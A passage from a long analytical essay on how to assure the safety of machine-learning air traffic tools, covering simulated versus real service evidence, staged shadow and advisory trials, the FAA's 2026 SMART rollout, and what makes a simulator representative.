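The test simulator would not reveal this, because it draws its errors from the same model as the training data. It would show one miss in 740, and a million more simulated hours would only make that figure more precise. Comparing single reports with live data would not reveal it either, since 400 metres is the right size for a single error. Engineers would find the mistake only by following the errors for a single aircraft over time.

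These numbers are invented, but persistent errors do occur. Katz and colleagues note that errors in bearings estimated from transponder signals are correlated in time. *A study of uncompensated latency in ADS-B reports* (2020) examined timing errors in the positions that aircraft broadcast about themselves, using 82 tracks from 40 aircraft. The timing was consistently late for some aircraft and consistently early for others. About two thirds of the errors were within roughly a tenth of a second, in which an airliner flies about 25 metres, so this bias would hardly affect a conflict tool, although a larger error with the same pattern would.

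*Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) uses a simpler error model, adding independent, zero-mean noise to each measured quantity. That study did not track aircraft over time, so it did not matter whether errors persisted, but persistence can matter for a conflict tool, which does track them. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) divides the probability of a near mid-air collision with an avoidance system by the probability without one, and its formula makes both conditional on a single altimeter error model. If that model is wrong, the ratio may be wrong too.

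Dolgov's spacecraft study measured how large the effect of a shared error can be. The model gave a range of orientations around each estimate, and Dolgov used synthetic images to calibrate these ranges to contain the true orientation 90 per cent of the time. The ranges met that target on other synthetic images, but on real photographs under the harsh lamp they contained the true orientation only 9 to 15 per cent of the time. The same renderer had produced the training and calibration images, so the calibration could not detect the renderer's errors.

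Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety argument templates for the UK's defence research laboratory, distinguish a "rebutting defeater", which is a reason to believe that a claim is false, from an "undercutting defeater", which is a reason to doubt it. The possibility of a shared assumption is an undercutting defeater. The simulated hours are weak support for the conflict tool's safety until someone rules that possibility out, but the possibility alone does not show that the tool is unsafe.

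Supporters of simulation can reply that a second, independently built simulator would expose the mistake, and there is some evidence for this. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking controllers for a four-legged robot inside neural networks that had learned to imitate its motion, then ran the controllers in a separate, hand-built physics simulator. Every network trained from scratch produced controllers that fell or stood still in the hand-built simulator. Singh did not test on a physical robot, so the disagreement does not show which simulator was closer to reality.

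Independence is also hard to achieve, because two teams may write all their own code and still base their altimeter error models on the same reference document. A developer would have to show independence for each assumption that matters, whereas real sensor data, live or recorded, test the error model directly. This premise is the strongest of the four, and the reply does not refute it.

### Equipment and responsible people

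*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) describes simulated data as typically clean and often lacking the noise, variability and rare events of real data. Real equipment also behaves in ways its users did not expect. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart in a fully virtual simulator and in a laboratory, where the real cart ran on rollers. Three problems appeared only in the laboratory. The cart seldom recognised a vehicle ahead, could not accelerate again after a brake instruction until it had stopped completely, and missed obstacles in its camera's blind spot. The researchers found that off-the-shelf equipment had behaved differently from what was assumed, and traced the problems to this rather than to the control algorithm.

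The laboratory was not fully realistic either. The vehicle was a picture printed on a panel, which the software often classified as a bed, most likely because of the white space around the car. The virtual simulator processed only about 57 seconds of data per minute, and its timing varied so much that the researchers could not repeat a test exactly. This matters for ground-based systems because a replay matches the original feed only if the timing is also right.

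A conflict tool has no camera, so it avoids many of the golf cart's problems. Engineers can simulate a failed radar or a late message, but they cannot simulate faults of a kind they do not know about. Shadow operation can expose the tool to such faults. For equipment, then, the premise supports shadow operation almost as strongly as real service.

The point about responsible controllers is harder to answer, because nobody acts on the tool's output in shadow operation. TCAS, for example, chooses a manoeuvre on the assumption that the pilot will respond after five seconds, and a simulation that makes the same assumption cannot test it. A controller who has to answer for the result may also use a tool differently from a volunteer in an exercise. Simulated or shadow operation may be enough to support a claim that the tool detects conflicts, but a claim that controllers work more safely with it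 still needs evidence from responsible controllers in real service.

### Hours that repeat one another

If 100 computers each replay the same 30 days of traffic, they log 72,000 hours of operation from only 720 hours of traffic. Small variations between runs add some new experience, but much less than 72,000 hours of different traffic would.

The published recording in Singh's study of the walking robot contains 10,000 rows of data in ten episodes. It includes thousands of overlapping 400-step sequences, but each episode yields only two that do not overlap. Singh therefore used 20 independent sequences as the sample size for long predictions.

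Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, worked out what such repetition does to a safety claim. If a product fails each run with probability *x* and the runs are independent, it passes *n* runs in a row with probability

(1 − *x*)ⁿ.

Salako and Zhao add a second quantity, λ, the probability that a run fails if the one before it failed. If λ equals *x*, the runs are independent. If λ is 1, the runs all succeed or all fail, so the product passes every run with probability 1 − *x*, however many runs there are.

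In their example, the requirement is a failure probability of no more than 1 in 10,000. Before testing, an assessor is 75 per cent confident that the product achieves 1 in 100,000 or better. If its failure probability is exactly 1 in 100,000 and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures is about 37 per cent after 100,000 runs and 1 in 22,000 after a million. If instead all the runs succeed or fail together, a product that just misses the requirement has a 99.99 per cent chance of no failures over any number of runs. A longer failure-free record is therefore stronger evidence that the product is the worse of the two.

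Salako and Zhao calculate the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's prior beliefs. If the assessor has some initial doubt that the runs are independent, that confidence rises at first and then falls as runs accumulate, even if none fails. This doubt may have ordinary causes, such as test cases that are too easy or output checks that miss failures.

The result is different if the product might contain no faults at all. Confidence then rises towards a limit of

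θ / (θ + (1 − *b*)φ),

where θ is the initial confidence that the product is fault-free, φ is the initial confidence that failures cluster, and *b* is the required failure probability. With θ at 70 per cent and φ at 10 per cent, the limit is about 87.5 per cent. This offers little comfort for machine learning. Salako and Zhao do not expect self-driving software to be fault-free, partly because it relies on imperfect learned models.

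All of this applies to real operation as well as simulation. Salako and Zhao wrote about operational testing in general, and one of their examples is a fleet of self-driving cars on real roads. Similarly, ten control centres under the same storm do not provide ten independent tests of a flow tool. The premise still holds as a rule to count distinct situations instead of hours, but that rule applies to service records too.

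### Models that depend on the simulator

A further objection is that a machine learning model can come to depend on accidental features of simulated data. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a competitor's account of a prizewinning system for folding cloth with a robot, describes a model that was trained only in simulation and came to rely on fine details of how the simulator rendered and encoded its images. This did no harm in the simulated round of the contest, but the real round required a lot of artificial variation in the training data. The only clean fix the competitor found was to make the data-collection and evaluation environments match, which in safety testing could hide the dependence.

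A conflict-detection tool could fail in a similar way if its developer adds artificial near-collisions to recorded traffic and the generator rounds positions differently from the real feed. The model could learn to recognise the rounding instead of the danger. It would then warn of every conflict from the same generator but might miss real ones.

Such dependence is not inevitable. In *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation*, Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a robot's navigation model in a simulator and another on real data. The simulator-trained version's success rate in real-world tests was 31 percentage points higher. This is good evidence for training in simulation, but because it comes from real-world tests, it gives less support to approving a model on its simulator results alone.

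### Retraining and the claimed record

A service record belongs to a particular product, and retraining changes the product. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) call a model modified with data from service "another, new static model". According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), general functional safety standards accept a "proven in use" argument only if the software binary is exactly the same and has a long history, such as a year or more under the industrial standard IEC 61508.

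This strictness is partly justified, because even brief retraining can have large effects. Singh took a published network that had produced successful walking controllers and retrained 18 copies on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced controllers that failed. These networks were simulators, but the same caution applies to a conflict tool, because a retrained version may score better on the standard accuracy test without keeping the behaviour that produced the old record.

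Discarding the whole record is probably excessive, though. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that some updates need only local re-assurance, while others may invalidate several safety claims. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, also criticise treating full reuse and rejection of old evidence as the only options. In their example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer conditions, with 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios are then worth about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as more winter scenarios are added. They count retraining as a similar kind of change but leave changes to the system itself for future work, so the figure of 120 does not apply to a retrained model.

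Retraining may be a bigger problem if only real service counts than if simulation counts too. A developer can rerun a year of simulated traffic on the new version within days, but a year of real service takes a year, and a system that is retrained often may never run that long without changing.

### Weaknesses of real service records

The strict view also depends on service records being good, and many are not. Unreported problems and mixed versions weaken them, as Ferrell and Ferrell's questions about service histories show. Some products cannot trap errors and may continue with wrong results, so the user has nothing to report. Suppliers may also fix minor problems that affect many customers before safety problems that affect few.

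Missing detail in operational records can mislead even a careful assessor. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned action or intervenes. Their illustrative record contains 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. A coarser record might show only four failures. They found that such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. For the conflict tool, a log that counts only "errors" would not distinguish four false warnings from four missed conflicts, which would be very different results.

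Service records also depend partly on simulation. To judge a warning that a controller has acted on, someone has to simulate the flight without the controller's action. Salako and Muhammad point out that the result depends on the model used. Any mistaken assumption in that model becomes part of the service record.

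## The case for partial credit earned in stages

Service records depend partly on simulation, so a regulator can use both kinds of evidence. On an intermediate view, the regulator permits limited real use on the basis of simulated operation, and grants the rest of the permission on the basis of real use. Simulated hours support a decision to let the system do a little more, under restrictions that limit the harm if the decision is wrong, but they are never converted into service hours.

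The view depends on each stage requiring a stronger claim than the last. A developer who wants to run a conflict tool on live data with its outputs withheld has to show only that the tool can't disturb the operational system. Before the controllers of one sector see its warnings, the developer has to show that they would probably catch its mistakes. Only full use requires a claim about how often the tool fails once people depend on it, and by then the earlier stages have produced some real evidence. Without these stages, a system would need service experience before it could enter service.

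### Replay and closed-loop simulation

Replay comes first because it takes few resources and developers can repeat it after every change. It shows whether the tool can handle a centre's own data, including its missing fields, duplicate messages and local routes. Engineers can also compare predicted paths with recorded ones on days kept out of the training data, at least for stretches of flight in which no controller intervened. However, recorded traffic can't react to the tool's advice, so replay can't show whether that advice would help.

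Progress should stop if the tool does clearly worse on those days than on the developer's own test data, because the developer has then misjudged either the model or the traffic. It should also stop if results are poor in one sector or one kind of weather, even if the average is good.

In closed-loop simulation with controllers, the traffic responds to their instructions. A turn that resolves one conflict may create another five minutes later, which a simulation can show only if it lets the aircraft turn. The simulation can also show whether controllers understand the warnings and have time to use them. Doubts remain because the pilots, sensor errors and equipment faults are all modelled, and because the participants know that no real aircraft are at risk.

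An exercise should count as a failure if a controller had to fix a problem that the tool's advice created, even if the aircraft never came too close. Assessors in Machine Basic Training applied a similar standard when they failed agents that had kept every pair of aircraft apart.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the tool receives a copy of the live data that feeds the operational system. The connection should run one way, so that a fault in the tool cannot slow or corrupt anything that controllers use. The tool produces its warnings or plans in real time, and a recorder stores each one with the time and the software version. Controllers do not see these outputs. Engineers later compare the stored outputs with what happened.

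The live data provide a test of assumptions that the tool and its simulator may share. In the earlier example of persistent surveillance errors, the tool's estimates of passing distance would be spread four times as widely around the true values as the developer expected. Engineers could see this within weeks by checking pairs of aircraft that received no instructions. Months of continuous running can also expose faults that build up slowly, such as the Patriot battery's clock drift.

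Warnings are harder to score than predictions. The controllers don't see the tool's warnings, but they see the traffic and will normally resolve a real conflict themselves. Suppose the tool issues 1,000 warnings in a month. In 900 cases, a controller gives one of the aircraft an instruction before the two would have met. In the other 100, neither aircraft receives an instruction and they pass safely, so those warnings were false. The 900 may all have been correct, or the controllers may have had other reasons for their instructions. The share of false warnings could therefore be anything from 10 to 100 per cent. To narrow the range, engineers have to simulate those 900 cases without the instructions, which relies again on some of the assumptions that shadow operation was supposed to test. The same uncertainty will arise wherever competent people are controlling the traffic.

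The gap is wider for a flow tool. Traffic managers put their own plan into effect, so a shadow trial can test the tool's forecast of demand under that plan, but it can't show what would have happened under the tool's plan.

The main limit of shadow operation is that it cannot show how controllers would respond to the outputs, because nobody responsible for traffic sees them. Controllers might ignore good warnings, accept bad advice when they are busy, or start to wait for the tool before acting. Their responses would also change the traffic, and with it the tool's next inputs. An off-duty controller could watch the outputs and note what they would have done, which is a fair test of whether the display makes sense, but not of how controllers would act when they are responsible for the result.

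A high error rate in shadow operation should stop progress. So should a large gap between the shadow and simulated error rates, even if the shadow rate is acceptable, because the gap means that the simulator misrepresented something. Until engineers know what it misrepresented, the closed-loop exercises are also in doubt, and they are the only evidence so far about how controllers respond.

Project Bluebird has planned a shadow trial of its air traffic control agents, but the trial does not appear to have taken place. All the agents' published assessment results come from simulated exercises. The project's hypothetical trial in one London sector would go further than shadow operation because controllers would see the agent's recommendations.

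### Restricted advisory use and full use

In restricted advisory use, controllers responsible for live traffic see the outputs for the first time. A provider might begin with one sector in light traffic, keep the existing conflict alarm running independently, and post an extra controller to watch. This produces the first real evidence about how controllers respond, if the provider records every recommendation and what the controller did with it. Ideally, it would also record, for a sample of recommendations, what the controller intended to do before seeing the advice.

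A short trial can't show whether controllers will keep responding to the tool in the same way. They watch a new tool closely, and their reliance on it may grow only over months. A rising acceptance rate in the log is ambiguous because it could reflect either growing trust or fading attention. The provider should stop the trial if controllers accept wrong advice that they would have rejected unaided, if they no longer read the warnings, or if the extra controller has to step in because of something the tool recommended.

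Full use lifts the restrictions but keeps the monitoring. A longer record in all seasons and sectors reduces the remaining doubts about reliance and ordinary failures, and lets the provider compare the failures it observes with those it predicted. Events too rare to show up in the record remain a problem, as NATS found after nearly five years with its flight plan software. The provider should decide in advance what result would return the tool to restricted use, because once a control centre depends on a tool, there will be pressure to explain away a bad result.

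A retrained model starts again at the first stage, though the second pass can be quicker. After replay and simulation, the provider can run the new version in shadow beside the old one, on the same live traffic, and examine every case where their outputs differ.

### The launch of SMART

The US regulator, the FAA, has endorsed the general idea. The principles in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) include introducing AI to aviation incrementally and gaining experience first in lower-risk uses. These principles are not an approval procedure, so much depends on how an organisation applies them. The FAA also operates the US air traffic control system, and in 2026 it introduced an AI tool of its own.

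The tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART), is a real counterpart to the flow tool described earlier. According to the FAA's *SMART One Pager*, it uses AI to analyse airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other constraints, then predicts traffic flows and recommends plans, which it updates through the day. The aim is to find problems early enough to adjust routes and departure times.

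The FAA deployed SMART quickly. It announced the project in April and awarded the contract to a software company, Air Space Intelligence (ASI), on 22 June (FAA, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence*, 2026). The FAA then planned a first operational demonstration in September, initially for traffic at 24,000 feet and above (AVweb, *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*). SMART went into limited use around Washington's three main airports on 21 September, thirteen weeks after the contract was awarded. On 10 November, 50 days later, the FAA extended it to the airspace of all 22 US en route control centres (Ryan, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*, 2026).

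From the outside, this resembles the last two stages, which are restricted advisory use in one region and then use everywhere. Much less is known about the stages that should have come before them.

### What is known about the testing

Neither the FAA nor ASI is known to have disclosed what tests SMART passed before 21 September, or whether they included simulation or shadow operation. Such tests may still have taken place. An airline was already using a similar ASI product, some testing may have preceded the contract, and the FAA may hold safety documents that it has not released.

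The FAA's SMART tool is separate from an older NASA project with a similar name, which has ended. NASA's *SMART-NAS for Safe Trajectory Based Operations Project Description* sets out a plan for a "shadow-mode" version of the national airspace system, in which researchers would examine new air traffic concepts in real time. The project shows that shadow testing of traffic management was an established idea in the United States, but it is not evidence that anyone tested SMART this way.

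The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, objected as soon as the tool was launched. It told Daleo that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation" of the program (*FAA’s Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*, 2026). Individual controllers could have taken part in trials without the union, but a closed-loop exercise is meant to show how the people affected will respond, and the union's absence makes it harder to assume that such exercises took place.

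Members of Congress then asked for the evidence in a letter of 9 October, writing that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports (Office of Representative Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). Several sources had told them that frontline safety staff had only days' notice of the launch, or none. They also objected to running the pilot in Washington, because a midair collision there had killed 67 people the year before.

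Their questions correspond closely to the evidence that a staged approach would require. Airways Magazine's *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System* lists them:

- whether the FAA made a formal in-service decision and completed a signed safety risk document before deployment
- whether it waived or shortened any review to meet the launch date
- which models SMART uses, and how anyone validated their accuracy
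- how it performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage
- whether controllers and traffic specialists can override a recommendation after their facility's leaders have accepted it

*Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the lawmakers also asked about an initial 90-day evaluation and the standards that SMART had to meet before the FAA expanded it. If the 90 days began at launch, they would have ended on 20 December, 40 days after the national expansion. The FAA may have had good early results, but if it expanded SMART before the evaluation ended, it is hard to see what result could have stopped the expansion.

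Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on 24 November. They said they had "yet to receive any substantive information" proving that the FAA had properly validated the system before the expansion, and they raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace. They asked for a reply by 30 November.

### How the FAA and the vendor answered

The FAA's main answer is that people make the decisions. According to Airways Magazine, the agency says its staff review every recommendation, local facility leaders can accept or decline scheduling suggestions, and SMART cannot replace controllers or take control of an aircraft. In an emailed reply in October, the agency added that it was still testing the tool, training employees and assessing the program.

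*Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported that "a good conversation" with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford eased some of Representative Don Beyer's worries. A week later, Beyer signed the letter asking for a pause. ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, responded to public anxiety by explaining the software in an interview with NPR, the US public radio network (Rose, 2026, *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*).

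The FAA has also reported that by 10 November SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, or between three and four a day, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. These figures are evidence of a benefit but weak evidence of safety, because they don't include how many recommendations staff declined and why, or whether any of the new routes added to the load on a busy sector.

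The period was also short. Fifty days is at most 1,200 hours, about a quarter of the six months that EUROCONTROL once required at SWAL 3, though the comparison is rough because the FAA has not said publicly what assurance level SMART needs. The time of year may matter more than the length. Late September to early November falls between the summer thunderstorms and the worst of the winter weather, when a flow tool's advice matters most.

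### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the national expansion, the FAA stopped departures across the country. The technical problem began at about 3.30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* page. ABC News' *FAA issues rare nationwide ground stop; no indication of 'nefarious attack'* (2026) described a communication issue that affected all the en route centres. Ryan's *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reported that flights resumed after more than four hours and that officials blamed ageing air traffic control equipment.

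The FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The FAA runs both systems, so an independent finding would be more convincing. But its explanation is consistent with a telecommunications failure, and the only reported link between SMART and the ground stop is the timing, so the event should not count against the tool.

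It would still be a useful entry in SMART's service record. A national ground stop makes every forecast of the day's traffic wrong within minutes. The time the tool took to detect this, and its recommendations when flights resumed, would be good evidence of how it behaves in unplanned conditions.

### Whether advisory use is really low-risk

Both the staged view and the FAA's defence of SMART assume that advice is safer than control. Critics can object that advice still shapes decisions, so a tool labelled "advisory" can affect live traffic before anyone has shown it is safe.

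SMART's chain of approval shows why the label can mislead. FAA specialists send its scheduling recommendations to the agency's national command centre, which passes them to the leaders of local facilities. Several people can therefore reject a bad plan, but if they all rely on SMART's picture of the traffic, they may all miss the same error. The controllers who handle the resulting flights come last, and they encounter an accepted recommendation only as the traffic that reaches them. This is why the lawmakers' question about overriding accepted advice is important.

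Supporters of staging can answer that the tool's influence on managers is measurable. On a random sample of days, managers could write down their own plan before they see the tool's. If they usually abandon a sound plan for a worse recommendation, human review is not working as a safeguard and the trial should stop. The harm from a single bad plan is also limited while the tool serves one region and managers can still do the work without it.

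The staged view therefore still holds despite the objection, but advisory use is not a harmless way to start testing. A tool should pass replay, closed-loop simulation and shadow operation before its advice reaches anyone who can act on it. If SMART skipped any of these, human review only partly makes up for it.

### Whether low-risk experience carries over

The FAA's principle of starting with lower-risk uses is also open to the objection that experience in an easy setting may reveal little about a hard one. Ferrell and Ferrell's rule that only experience in similar operations counts was meant to prevent overreliance on such experience.

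ASI's earlier product, Flyways, is a good test case. It suggests more efficient routes to the dispatchers who plan Alaska Airlines' flights. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the airline credits Flyways with cutting annual flying time by tens of thousands of hours and fuel use by about a million gallons. Michigan Public (2026), which carried the same NPR story, notes that sceptics wonder whether the technology can scale up to the national airspace.

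Some of the experience probably carries over. If SMART shares software with Flyways, years of airline use would be evidence that the shared parts handle weather and traffic data reliably. That use would be weaker evidence about the effects of the tool's advice. When one airline moves a few flights away from a crowded area, traffic elsewhere barely changes, so the forecast it acted on stays roughly correct. When the FAA does the same for every airline, the flights may crowd the next area instead. The tool then has to predict traffic that its own recommendations helped create, which Flyways seldom had to do. An airline also looks for the best plan for its own fleet, whereas the FAA has to divide limited capacity among competitors and protect controllers from overload.

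The same difficulty arises as the use of a single tool expands. Fifty days of evidence from around Washington are relevant to the centre that covers Washington, but less so to centres with different routes, weather and staffing. A conflict tool that has worked well in light traffic has rarely been used in the crowded conditions where a missed warning would be most dangerous, and the controllers using it have had time to check all its output.

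A regulator can deal with much of this by dividing the claim into parts. Experience showing that the data feeds are reliable may transfer almost entirely, while experience of how controllers respond under pressure may not transfer at all. Each expansion would then need new evidence only for the parts that change, and a shadow run in the new region could supply some of it before anyone there sees the advice. Progress would be slower than SMART's, but a provider could still start with the low-risk stages, as long as it did not treat success there as proof for the later ones.

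## What makes a simulated environment representative

A simulated environment is representative to the degree that it matches real operation in every respect that could affect the safety claim being made. No simulator is representative in general, because different claims depend on different aspects of operation. A regulator that divides a safety claim into parts therefore has to decide for each part whether results from the test environment will carry over to real operation.

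Whether the conflict tool processes every position report within one second depends on the computer, the network and the number of aircraft, but hardly at all on how realistically those aircraft fly. Whether it misses fewer than one conflict in 1,000 depends on which kinds of conflict occur and how often. Whether controllers keep aircraft apart more reliably with it also depends on the controllers. A test bench that sends random aircraft positions at the right rate could therefore be representative for the claim about processing time but useless for the claims about missed conflicts and controller performance.

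### Fidelity, accuracy, completeness and coverage

Fidelity is how realistically a simulator reproduces the things it models. A simulator can move every aircraft exactly as a real one would and still put too few in the sector. Accuracy is how close a value is to the truth. The tool's accuracy in a simulator predicts its accuracy in service only if the simulator is representative. Coverage is the share of a list, such as sectors or types of encounter, that the tests have exercised, regardless of how often each item occurs in practice.

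EASA formally defines completeness and representativeness for data sets. A data set is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain (ODD), and representative if its key characteristics are distributed much as they are in the inputs that the system will actually receive. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* quotes both definitions. It reports on a two-year research project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, and its opinions are theirs, not the agency's.

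A data set can be complete or representative without being both. Suppose storms affect 2 per cent of real encounters between aircraft. A test set with equal numbers of encounters in each kind of weather may be complete, but it contains far too many storms to be representative. A thousand encounters chosen at random from last year's traffic would be roughly representative, but might include no emergency descents.

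### Operational domain, ODD and operational profile

The operational domain is the full set of conditions in which the whole system has to work. The operational design domain (ODD) is the narrower set for which developers designed the machine learning part. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, describes how to derive the ODD from the operational domain. They call this work a cornerstone of the future ED-324. Engineers start with the operational domain and allocate part of it to each layer of the system, down to the model. At each layer they list parameters, the permitted range of each and, where relevant, how often its values occur.

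Kaakai and colleagues group the parameters by whether they describe the system's environment, operation or health. The permitted region is often smaller than the ranges suggest, because some combinations of values are excluded even when each value is within its range. For example, an aircraft can't fly as slowly at high altitude as near the ground.

The table shows what an ODD might contain for the conflict tool and what the operational profile (the frequencies found in real use) would add. The values are invented.

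| Parameter | Group | Range in the ODD | What the operational profile adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in the sector | Environment | 0 to 25 | Share of hours at each traffic level |
| Rate of climb or descent | Environment | up to 5,000 feet per minute | Share of encounters with a climbing or descending aircraft |
| Wind at cruising height | Environment | up to 200 knots | Frequency of each wind speed by season |
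| Sectors combined at one workstation | Operation | 1 to 4 | Share of hours in each arrangement |
| Age of the latest position report | Health | up to 12 seconds | How often reports are late, and for how long |

Tests confined to the model's operational design domain can miss problems in the rest of the system. In an example by Kaakai and colleagues, a component with a learned model handles take-off at airfields from 1,300 feet below sea level upwards. The developers have too little data from below sea level, so they restrict the model to zero feet and above, and something other than the model has to handle the lower airfields. The conflict tool has a similar boundary. When a position report is more than 12 seconds old, the software around the model should withhold the warning and alert the controller. A simulator that never produces such a report can't test whether the software does so.

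The hardest problem is a parameter missing from the description of the operational design domain (ODD). Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that fall within every specified range but would fall outside the ODD if the missing parameter were included. A new type of drone might fall within every range and still turn much more slowly than any aircraft in the training data. Developers also have little help in choosing parameters. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) notes that EASA specifies certain properties of ODDs but gives no guidance on format or methodology.

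### The mix of conditions and their order

A claim that the tool works throughout its operational design domain (ODD) requires tests across the full range of each operating condition, including the limits. A claim about how often it fails also requires simulating those conditions as often as they occur in service, or correcting the estimate for the difference.

Checking one parameter at a time can hide a mismatch. EASA's MLEAP study examined a set of air traffic control recordings in which women spoke 25 per cent of the samples, against a reference figure of 4.9 per cent for women among pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians together. When the researchers separated the roles, they found that almost all of the mismatch was among controllers. Women accounted for about half of the controller recordings, against about 20 per cent of real controllers. They accounted for 5.6 per cent of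 the pilot recordings, close to their share of pilots worldwide. Similarly, a simulator might produce the right number of storms and the right number of radar failures but never both at once, although lightning can cause a radar to fail.

The order of events matters too. If engineers cut a day of traffic into one-minute pieces and shuffle them, each situation occurs as often as before, but traffic no longer builds up towards a peak and a storm no longer moves across the sector. This would not affect the test of a tool that processes each moment separately, but it would greatly change the test of one that tracks aircraft over time or slows down as its memory fills.

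### Hardware, delays and missing messages

A simulator needs the same delays as the real data feed. If real position reports arrive six seconds late and simulated ones arrive at once, the tool will face a position error in service that was absent in testing. An airliner at 480 knots covers 0.8 nautical miles in six seconds, about a sixth of a five-mile minimum separation. For claims about speed or reliability, the simulator also needs the same hardware and interfaces as the real system, or evidence that the differences do not matter.

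The simulation must also match how missing messages are spread over time, not just their average rate. A simulator that drops one report in a hundred at random has the same average loss as a real feed that fails completely for 36 seconds every hour. The tool can easily fill in a single missing report, but in 36 seconds two airliners flying towards each other, each at 480 knots, come 9.6 nautical miles closer.

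### When traffic responds to the tool

Suppose a replay reaches 10.00, and the tool predicts that aircraft A and B will come too close at 10.08 and advises turning A. In the recording, the controller had no such tool and told B to climb at 10.03.

If a controller had followed the advice, A would have turned at about 10.01. From then on, A's position in the replay differs from where it would have been. The tool may repeat its warning because A has not turned. If the turn would have put A in conflict with a third aircraft, the replay will not show it. The replay is still representative for the claim that the tool detected the original problem at 10.00, but not for the claim that following its advice keeps aircraft apart.

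How quickly this makes a replay unusable depends on the tool. A conflict tool's advice usually changes the path of one aircraft, so engineers can stop the replay at that point and restart it from real data a few minutes later. The flow tool might propose delays for fifty flights, which would alter traffic in many sectors for hours. Engineers could use almost nothing recorded after the proposal to test its consequences.

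Closed-loop simulation lets aircraft A turn, but developers have to decide how it turns, how soon the pilot responds and whether the controller accepts the advice at all. A closed-loop simulator doesn't represent a control room if every controller in it accepts every recommendation at once. Developers who use closed-loop simulation are therefore replacing recorded traffic, which can't respond to advice, with simulated traffic whose behaviour is partly invented.

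A simulator can also combine the two, as the London digital twin does by surrounding its simulated sectors with recorded or live traffic. This works well for testing advice within one sector, but less well for testing effects on the neighbouring sector, where the traffic can't adjust to an aircraft that arrives late or at an unexpected height.

### Controllers, seasons and years

To support a claim about safety in use, a simulation must also reproduce the mistakes real controllers make, such as pressing the wrong button, and the habits they form that no procedure describes, such as letting aircraft take short cuts.

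A simulator's match to real operations is also temporary. An aircraft flying at 450 knots through the air crosses the ground at 600 knots with a 150-knot tailwind and at 300 knots with a 150-knot headwind. Winds of that strength are more common in winter, so a simulator built from summer data may contain few of them. Over several years, airlines buy new aircraft and providers redraw sectors. A developer who calls a simulator representative should therefore state the period for which this is true and which changes would require a new check.

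### Some hard cases

A highly realistic simulator can still give the wrong overall miss rate if its mix of traffic is wrong. For example, the conflict tool might miss one conflict in 1,000 between level aircraft and one in 50 when an aircraft is climbing or descending. If 90 per cent of conflicts in the simulator are between level aircraft, the tool misses about 29 in 10,000 there. At a centre near several airports, where the share is only 40 per cent, it misses 124 in 10,000. The simulator is representative for the miss rate in each kind of conflict, but its overall rate is less than a quarter of the real one. Engineers can correct this by reweighting the results if they know the real mix.

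A crude simulator can be good enough for a narrow claim. A short program that generates flight plans with duplicate waypoint names could show whether software handles duplicates as its specification requires, even if the program doesn't model aircraft movement. The UK flight plan software that failed in 2023 lacked a rule for handling such duplicates. A failure in this kind of test is informative as long as the triggering input could occur in service, but a thousand successes would not show how often the software fails in ordinary use.

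Developers often enrich a test set with rare events, which makes it more complete but less representative. In *MLEAP*, the executive summary of the EASA study, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues describe this trade-off as necessary because developers have to amplify rare cases to model them correctly. For testing, the sensible solution is to keep one set with realistic frequencies to support claims about the overall failure rate, and a separate enriched set to support claims about particular dangers.

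Data from one airport can sometimes stand in for another's. If both use the same message format and surveillance equipment, tests at one are good evidence that the tool reads its inputs correctly at the other, but not that it will avoid false warnings there if the second airport has crossing runways or mountains that restrict its approach paths. French accents are heavily represented in the recordings MLEAP examined, so a good result on them would be more convincing for a control centre in France than for one in Poland. More data from the original airport would not make up for any of these differences.

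### EASA's guidance and the MLEAP study

In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA asks machine learning developers to assess the completeness and representativeness of their training, validation and test data against the ODD. It treats both properties as prerequisites for any guarantee about performance on new data. EASA describes the paper as not yet definitive or detailed guidance. It published a proposed third issue on 3 June (EASA, 2026).

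The MLEAP project looked for practical ways to meet these expectations. Its aviation data came from speech recognition for air traffic control, visual inspection of aircraft for damage, and ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. The table shows the results of the main methods.

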